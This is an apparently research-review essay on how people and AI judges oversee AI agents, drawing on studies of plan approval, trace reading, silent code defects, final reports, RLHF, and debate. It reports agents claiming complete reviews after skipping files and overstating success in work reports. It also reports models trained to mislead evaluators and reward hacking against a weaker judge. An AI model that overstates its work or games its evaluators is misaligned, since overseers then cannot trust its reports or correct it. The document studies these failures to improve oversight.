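| Final report, after the run | Gaps that the agent admits | Gaps that it leaves out or denies |

### Approving a plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. They had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The researchers considered three of the agent's plans sound and three flawed. After reading each plan, people said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plans nor step in while the agent worked.

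| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People trusted nearly all the plans, regardless of what happened next. A second group also had to accept the plans as written. Across both groups, people distrusted the same share of flawed and sound plans, about 13%, so their trust did not distinguish between the two (d′ = 0).

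The currency plan put both trades into one step, but this agent could take only one action per step, so it made only one trade. The instructions had explained that rule, but a plan that mentions both trades looks complete, and a reader has to think about how the agent works to see the problem. The trip plan didn't have this flaw. The agent usually failed later, when it picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and nobody could have learned that from the plan. Trusting the credit card plan was more reasonable than the label "flawed" suggests, since the agent usually succeeded anyway.

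Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate for the currency trades from zero to about 10%, but people also made good plans worse. When the agent then did the alarm task alone, it succeeded 75% of the time with edited plans and 95% of the time with the originals.

The participants were members of the public using a system with unusual rules. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and current models write better plans. But the plan for the trip was already sound, so a better one would not have prevented the failures there.

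### Stepping in during a run

Some people in the same experiment approved or corrected each action before the agent took it. This raised the success rate on the trip task from 6% to 23%, because some of them noticed the wrong itinerary. But success was slightly lower on several other tasks, and the average across all six barely changed, from 54% without approvals to 53% with them. People who approved each action were also no better at telling whether the final outcome was correct.

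Most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do something else while the agent ran and come back later. One of them found it hard to go back through the record after missing something as it happened.

An organization could have another AI system supervise the agent. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested five AI models as supervisors, but no people. The agents they supervised issued refunds, canceled orders and corrected stock records for a simulated online retailer. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace the action with a different one, but only once per run. The researchers then restored the simulation to the moment of the replacement and let the agent continue, five times with the replacement and five times with its original action.

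Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure. The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of those, and their replacements raised the agents' success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. The supervisors also stepped in on one to eight of the 25 runs that were going well. This did little harm in the simulation, but if only 2% of runs were heading for failure, most interventions would be false alarms.

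One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was better at explaining failures than at preventing them. When it saw the whole trace and knew that the run had failed, the correction it chose raised the success rate by 45 points. When it supervised the same runs live, it raised the rate by 31 points. It often stepped in early and had the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference between the two roles.

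People may find live supervision harder than these models did. The models had to make an average of 17 decisions per run, rereading a growing log each time.

### Finding errors in a finished trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on whether people find errors using Magentic-UI's trace. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

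Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this calculation were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and many concentrated on the final answer. Reading the trace didn't always help. One participant, who ordered extras with a pizza, read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

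In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three shorter views. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short text with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements, with a check mark beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions behind the answer, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants could still open the full trace.

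| View | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Each view came with its own three tasks, so the list may look best simply because wrong answers were easier to spot in its tasks. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgments out of 23. With the list, participants spent the most time on wrong answers and opened the full trace most often, so some of the benefit may have come from extra work.

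The third study made a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants judged answers, half of which were wrong, using the ordinary trace for some and a redesigned view for others. The researchers balanced the tasks between the two. The redesigned view put the list beside the trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it.

Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new view. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each view, so the small difference in accuracy came entirely from judging right answers. Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new view, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new view, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. With the new view, they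 were more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one (4.2).

The check marks may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand and checked off a requirement if the trace recorded that the agent had met it, even when the trace was wrong. A participant could therefore mistake a check mark for independent confirmation when it only repeated the agent's own account.

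### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". They probably were logical. To work out the saving at the aquarium, a careful agent looks up the prices, adds up the tickets and subtracts the cost of the passes. An agent that guesses the youth price follows almost the same steps, so a flowchart of them looks the same.

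A process that looks reasonable is good evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers usually come from processes that look odd. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. An overseer who sees a reasonable process should lower their estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong only from 50% to 47%. An odd process should raise it to 75%. The overseer can therefore treat an odd process as a warning, but has little reason to accept an answer because its process looks reasonable.

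An agent can get most steps of a long task right and still produce a wrong result. If it gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, it will get the whole task right only 54% of the time. An overseer who spot-checks a few steps will usually find nothing wrong.

A trace also doesn't show steps the agent should have taken but didn't. In another task from the first study, the agent had to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and it usually failed because it never scrolled down to the appetizer section. As with omissions from a summary, checking the recipes it did report would not reveal the missing ones. The list of assumptions partly addresses this problem. With the ordinary trace, only two participants noticed that the agent in the aquarium task had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

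### Silent defects in code

Programmers can test an agent's code as well as read about it, but they still miss many silent defects, which trigger no visible warning. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and code that passed the checks but broke one of the requirements in the other two. The programmers were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

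The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was a small version of the shop's billing problem. The code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither the provided example nor a test with a canceled charge would reveal this. A programmer could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far programmers got with each of the 71 silent defects.

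| Stage reached | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The programmers fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest loss came between the first two stages, when people reran the example or asked the agent to check its own code but didn't check anything in particular themselves. In five cases, a programmer ran a test that exposed the fault but didn't realize what the result meant.

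Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Programmers presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have made an unsuccessful review succeed. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing in successful reviews (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

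People's confidence did not indicate which of their reviews had succeeded, but their sense of how thorough they had been was a better indicator. Sixteen programmers caught one of two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated the thoroughness of their checking almost a point higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the defect. An overseer might therefore learn more by asking "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than "Am I sure it's right?"

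A visible failure seems to have made programmers more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, programmers did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

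Seeing their results may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the programmers learned how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before that and 51% afterward. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were more likely to recognize a defect. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

Experience also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Professional developers might do better, but they would encounter faults less often than participants did in this experiment, where four of the six tasks started with faulty code. People become less ready to raise an alarm when faults are rare.

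### Final reports that overstate the work

Many users read only the final report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues compared each of 435 reports, from a random sample of real sessions between developers and agents, with the record of its session. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or didn't support it, so some of these claims may still have been true. An unfaithful claim also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent intended to deceive anyone. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on false reports of completed tasks, similarly defines such reports by their mismatch with the record, whatever the cause.

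Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Some of these reports came with real evidence. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place and left the pull request the user wanted updated unchanged. In another, the agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" after a successful health check, but the check had covered the previous version of the software.

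Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to resolve each claim they challenged. These were only the claims they had noticed, and the unchallenged ones may be of different kinds.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked at whether agents report how much they have read. They asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payment service, and planted one to four defects in each collection. The files were short enough for every model to take in all at once. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. The table covers all 1,140 runs.

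| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but they also told the user not to rely on the review. The other reports would be hard to tell apart without the trace. Assuming that agents that opened every file reported no gap, only 37% of the reports without an admitted gap followed a review of every file. Those reviews missed 45% of the planted defects overall.

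Among runs in which the agent skipped files, the share with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. Newer models have come out since. Smyth and colleagues chose long, demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so their figures don't apply to every job an agent does.

Agents' descriptions of their pull requests seem to be more accurate. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents. The rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% depending on the agent. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their code changes.

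These results can be consistent with the 37%, because the researchers measured different things. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score based on clues such as whether the description mentions tests when no test file has changed. The score caught only about 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample, and it can't show whether a described fix works. In the billing example, anyone can look in the files for the change described by "the old provider's code is gone", but "refunds work as before" describes an effect, the kind of claim that agents in the real sessions most often overstated.

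Gong and colleagues also classified 432 descriptions that were partly or clearly mismatched. In 45% of them, the agent described changes that it hadn't made, and in 22% it left out significant ones. Projects accepted only 28% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, but more than half of the mismatched pull requests came from one agent, GitHub Copilot. Projects accepted just 3% of Copilot's mismatched pull requests, many of which may have been unfinished drafts with placeholder text. For another agent, Cursor, projects accepted 68% of the mismatched pull requests and 73% of the others, so reviewers may have missed the mismatches or not minded them.

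### Comparing the report with the trace

An overseer can catch many false claims by looking for the evidence behind each one. Traces are often too long for this, but AI systems can do some of the searching. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and traces and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They also built a detector, based on the same model, that checks for the kinds of error they had found in earlier reports.

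| | Simple question | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 60% | 87% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 4% | 2% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Unfaithful claims among those passed | 10% | 3% |

The figures imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful, so even the simple question halved that rate among the claims that passed. The detector may do worse elsewhere, since the same researchers defined the errors, labeled the claims and built it. It also checks claims only against the trace. If the agent never tested a refund, the detector can flag the claim that refunds work, but someone still has to find out whether they do.

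*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving reviewers a short list of facts from the trace, each linked to its source step. The list would separate what the agent wrote from what its tools returned. This matters because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. The output of a test command is better evidence, but only of what the test covers.

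Estes and colleagues have not yet tested their lists on reviewers, but the lists would include useful facts: which checks the agent ran after its last edit, whether those checks were the project's own tests or scripts the agent had written, and whether the agent changed a test between runs. In the billing example, "all tests pass" would mean much less if the trace showed that the agent had rewritten the refund test an hour into the job and had edited six more files after last running it.

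## Previews chosen or written by the system being judged

An agent that writes its own final report also chooses which results to include, so the report can be accurate and still make the work look better than it is. This can happen without any attempt to mislead, when someone picks the best-looking of many candidates. It can also happen when the agent leaves out bad results it knows about, or when developers trained it on the approval of people who saw only previews.

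### Picking the best-looking candidate

Suppose a coding agent makes 100 attempts at the shop's billing job, and a program shows the programmer the attempt with the best report. If preview scores correlate at r with the true quality of the work, then

expected quality = r × expected preview score

where both are in standard deviations above the average of all the candidates. The highest of 100 scores from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.39, as in the meta-analysis of short clips of behavior, the work behind that report is on average only about 1 standard deviation better than a typical attempt. The table also shows the result for a correlation of 0.13, as for the new companies.

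| Number of candidates | Preview score of the best-looking one | Its quality if r = 0.39 | Its quality if r = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.26 | 0.42 |

If previews and finished work both average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the winning report makes the work look like an 85, but the work averages about 70. That is still better than the 60 expected from picking at random. But a programmer who expects an 85 will usually be disappointed, and about one time in seven the chosen work is worse than the average attempt.

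The gap comes from everything else that raises a preview score, such as a confident tone or an easy set of tests. At a correlation of 0.39, the winner is about 1 standard deviation above average in quality but 2.3 in these other influences combined. An organization that funds the best-scoring of many research proposals should expect a similar drop, in addition to any caused by reviewers who assume that the method will work.

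The formula assumes that quality rises linearly with preview scores, even among the best scores. The 2.5 also assumes that candidates are independent and their scores follow a bell curve, but 100 attempts by one model may be close copies of each other. r has to be measured on candidates like the ones being chosen from. The 0.39 comes from averaged ratings of people on video, so it only illustrates the calculation.

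Under these assumptions, a report whose preview scores 2.5 has the same expected quality whether that preview was the only one or beat 99 others. An overseer who knows what an average preview looks like can therefore correct for the selection without knowing how many candidates there were. Seeing only the winners prevents this correction, because a report that looks like an 85 will seem ordinary.

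This correction fails when an agent picks among many excerpts from one piece of work. If it can choose from 100 excerpts of an average billing job, and their scores vary independently around the quality of the job, the best one will score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average excerpt. The overseer would see an excerpt that scores about 85 from a job that deserves a 60. Choosing the excerpt at random avoids this problem.

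### What to infer from a missing result

An agent that knows which of its results are weak can leave them out. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that leaving them out should fail against a skeptical audience.

Suppose many agents have each tested their billing code on 100 refunds, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally common. An agent can report its score or omit it, but can't fake it. If overseers assume a missing score is average, they credit it with 50, and every agent with more than 50 does better by reporting. The agents that still omit their scores then average 25. Once overseers realize this, they credit a missing score with 25, so agents with scores between 25 and 50 also do better by reporting. The average missing score falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst agents have no reason to report.

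This argument holds only if overseers know that a score exists. If one agent in five never ran the tests, a missing score might mean a bad result or no result. Agents with scores below about 31 can then omit them, even if overseers reason perfectly, because the untested agents raise the average of the group that reports no score. Overseers must also notice that something is missing, which was the difficulty with the one-sentence report on the fraud filter.

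Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game. One player had private information and could disclose it to a second player, who then acted. The informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the second players to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many of the second players were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback.

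Overseers often don't get that feedback, since nobody may tell them what a report left out. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". An organization can help its overseers by deciding in advance which results every report must contain. If the form for a billing job has a line for refund tests, the overseer can see when the line is empty and treat the tests as failed until the agent fills it in.

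### Training that raises approval without raising correctness

Training on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback) can also teach a system to produce flattering previews, because raters with little time may approve wrong outputs.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two tasks, using models that were small even then. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups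 earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using ratings that people had given to similar arguments and the other using a large public collection of preferences between chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

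| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

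Training raised approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the first case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correctness, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem seems to come from the reward rather than from this kind of training itself.

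The formula for picking the best-looking candidate would not have predicted this result, because it covers only choosing among outputs that a model already produces. Evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.49 with correctness, so by that formula, choosing the programs they liked best should have given more correct ones. Training also changes what the model produces, and can move it toward wrong outputs that people approve. A test of how well overseers judge a model's work may therefore be out of date after the next round of training.

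### Newer models and weaker judges

Developers now often use an AI system as the judge in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right, and the first model's reward depended on that judgment. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

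The judge's approval kept rising during training, but the model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. The judge also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Developers without an answer key would have seen only the rising approval and would not have known when to stop training. The judge was an AI system, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a similar process would mislead people.

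One possible remedy is to save careful reviewers for suspicious outputs. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple lie detector on a model's internal activity instead of its text. They sent flagged responses to a trusted reviewer and the rest to a cheaper one that false statements could fool, then trained models on the resulting preferences.

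At the strictest setting, the detector flagged 99% of the deceptive responses in the training data. Even so, the rate of undetected deception after training was high, though it fell with model size, from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The detector evidently missed far more deception in the trained models' responses than in the original data.

The method saves work only if the detector raises few false alarms. At a setting that caught 90% of deceptive responses, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of the honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% of those from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other data flagged up to 14% of Llama's honest responses and up to 67% of Qwen's. With that many false alarms, a trusted reviewer would spend most of the time on honest work. The test was also artificial, since a system that only read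 the conversation could easily have spotted the lies.

### An opponent who also chooses what the judge sees

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a remedy in which a second AI system argues against the first. The two take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one system leaves out something important, the other has a reason to bring it up, so the overseer no longer has to guess what is missing. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

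An opponent can be especially useful against a local fault. Irving and colleagues give an example about counting prime numbers, and the same method would work for the shop's refunds. Suppose an agent reports the total refunded on about a million orders, and the total is wrong because of one order:

1. The agent splits the orders into two halves and gives a total for each. The two totals must add up to the original one, so at least one of them is wrong.
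2. The opponent points to the half with the wrong total, and the agent splits that half in two.
3. After about 20 such rounds, one order is left, and the overseer looks it up.

An overseer who opened orders at random would almost never find the error. But the method works only if the opponent knows where the error is and the question divides into parts this neatly.

Irving and colleagues tried a simpler version with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random from the digit, the network identified 59.4% of the digits. The researchers then had two computer players that could both see the whole image take turns revealing three pixels each, without altering any. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

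With pixels chosen this way, the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. The test was strict because the liar won an image if any of the nine wrong digits could fool the judge, though the liar had to name a digit before the first pixel appeared. When the liar could win with any wrong digit without naming one first, the honest player's share fell to 74.4%.

An overseer can also ask an agent to commit to specific claims, such as "a partial refund on an expired card reaches the customer," before a second system examines them. A vaguer claim like "refunds work" would leave the agent room to change what it meant.

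### Human judges and reading questions

Early tests with people were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. One group saw only the story, a second also saw short passages that writers had picked to support each answer, and a third saw written arguments as well. The passages improved accuracy, but the arguments had no clear effect.

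A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counterarguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and selected passages, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counterarguments. The difference was not significant.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges. The human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short verified quotes. Each round could reveal up to about 1.8% of the story. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and could reveal as much text per round as both debaters together.

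*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design but had language models argue in place of people. The table shows how often human judges were right.

| Experiment | Access to the story | No arguments | One adviser | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with counterarguments | Whole story, for up to five minutes | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
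| Michael and colleagues | Quotes chosen by the people arguing | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotes chosen by the models arguing | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges in the last experiment were nearly as accurate as people who could read the story. An earlier group with full access had answered 89% of such questions correctly, though Khan and colleagues used a somewhat easier selection. Their judges could also tell fairly well which of their own answers were right. In debates that judges only read, they were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. Letting judges ask the debaters questions didn't improve accuracy.

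Khan and colleagues also tested, with AI judges, what happens when a program picks the most persuasive of several arguments. With a single adviser, this made the judge less accurate, because it helped wrong advisers more than right ones. The judge became more accurate when two debaters argued opposite sides and both were more persuasive. An organization that shows its overseers only the most convincing of many reports may therefore make their job harder, unless it also shows them an equally convincing case for the other side.

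### Why debate helps in some experiments and not others

Access to the source explains part of the difference. Judges who can't see the source depend on the debaters for evidence, so a second debater can supply a passage the first left out. Judges who can see it may find that passage themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the source is visible, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from reasoning about it better. An overseer who has access to forty files but little time to read them falls between these two kinds of judge.

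The quality of the arguments also matters. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debate had no advantage over a single adviser when GPT-4 made the arguments. When humans debated, 46% of the judges' mistakes happened because an honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which better debaters should do less often. When a single human advised the judge, 52% of the mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, and more skilled advisers would probably make this problem worse.

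The single adviser is a deliberately harsh comparison, since a real AI system doesn't defend wrong answers half the time. When most of a system's answers are right, debate helps only if it exposes enough wrong answers without making the overseer reject too many right ones.

Debate seems to help less when judges can't check the evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% afterward. The gains were similar for people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who doubted it. A single adviser who disagreed with a person's initial view lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among people who had accepted the consensus.

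*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on both sides. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and each debater made three statements of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterward, while a single adviser produced no improvement.

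This shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged those debates, so the difference could be due to chance. Groups did better when the researchers combined their votes by weight, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

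Elasky and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on AI judges that saw both the problem and the proposed solution. One model wrote a program or answered a logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with the result. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting many more of the right ones.

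In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the explanation fits the other experiments. A critic helps most when it points to something the judge can check. In the billing case, a second agent might show the programmer a refund that produces the wrong balance, which the programmer could run in a minute. A paragraph about why the code is probably unreliable would be much less useful. One critique may also be enough, since further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

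### Training with an opponent

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether an opponent can keep a judge accurate during training. They trained their model to play two roles, with one copy solving the mathematics problem and the other criticizing the solution. The critic's reward rose when the judge rejected the solution.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without the critic, and didn't collapse as training continued. The model reached 77.3% when it was rewarded directly for correct answers, so the critic recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by learning from a weaker judge's approval.

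The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics trained this way will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. An organization that gives its overseers an AI critic should therefore include some work it already knows is sound, and count how often the critic persuades them to reject it.

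## Deciding when to open the full work

A critic can help an overseer find where to look, but someone still has to decide which work to examine in full. An overseer who goes by instinct will open the work when the preview seems to show too little to judge it. That succeeds only if people can tell when they have seen too little, and several experiments suggest that they often can't.

### Not noticing what is missing

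In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 people read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. Some read an article with three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The rest read only the neutral point and the three arguments on one side.

People who saw one side thought their information was as adequate as people who saw both, and felt as competent to decide. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65. But the missing arguments strongly affected what people recommended. About 55% of people with the full article favored merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who saw only the arguments for it and 23% of those who saw only the arguments against. When Gehlbach and colleagues later showed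 some of the people who had seen one side the other arguments, that group's overall support for merging moved to about the level in the full-article group, and their confidence fell to 67.

Readers of the one-sided articles had no sign that anything was missing. A programmer who gets a five-sentence report on forty files knows that it leaves a lot out, but not which omissions matter.

A preview can also make people slightly less overconfident than they would be with no information. Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux (2019, *A Little Bit of Knowledge*) showed each of 990 people one of three things: a newspaper article on genetically modified food, a mock Facebook feed that included a short preview of the article, or nothing. Everyone then answered six factual questions and estimated how many they got right. On average, people who saw nothing overestimated their score by 0.9 questions, those who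 saw the preview by 0.6, and those who read the article by almost nothing.

After seeing the preview, people who strongly seek out emotional experiences overestimated their score by about one question, while people at the other extreme judged theirs accurately. With the full article, this trait made no difference.

### Research that only confirms

An overseer who looks further may still miss the problem. Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which of two answers was right. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, estimated again, searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

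On the other 12, people's confidence in the AI's answer rose further after the search, although useful research should on average have lowered it. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But finding no contradiction is weak evidence when a nonexpert probably wouldn't find or recognize one in 20 minutes.

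Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by the same AI, but this didn't make them more accurate. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a nonexpert toward the right answer. Recchia and colleagues also offered some participants an extra $15 for almost every correct answer, but these participants still became more confident in wrong answers.

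The 106 participants in the main experiment ended up answering about 74% of the questions correctly. They could have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the AI without any research. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing the AI's answers, averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than anyone in the main experiment. That group is too small to show that working alone is better, but its results give overseers some reason to write down what they expect before they read an AI system's conclusion.

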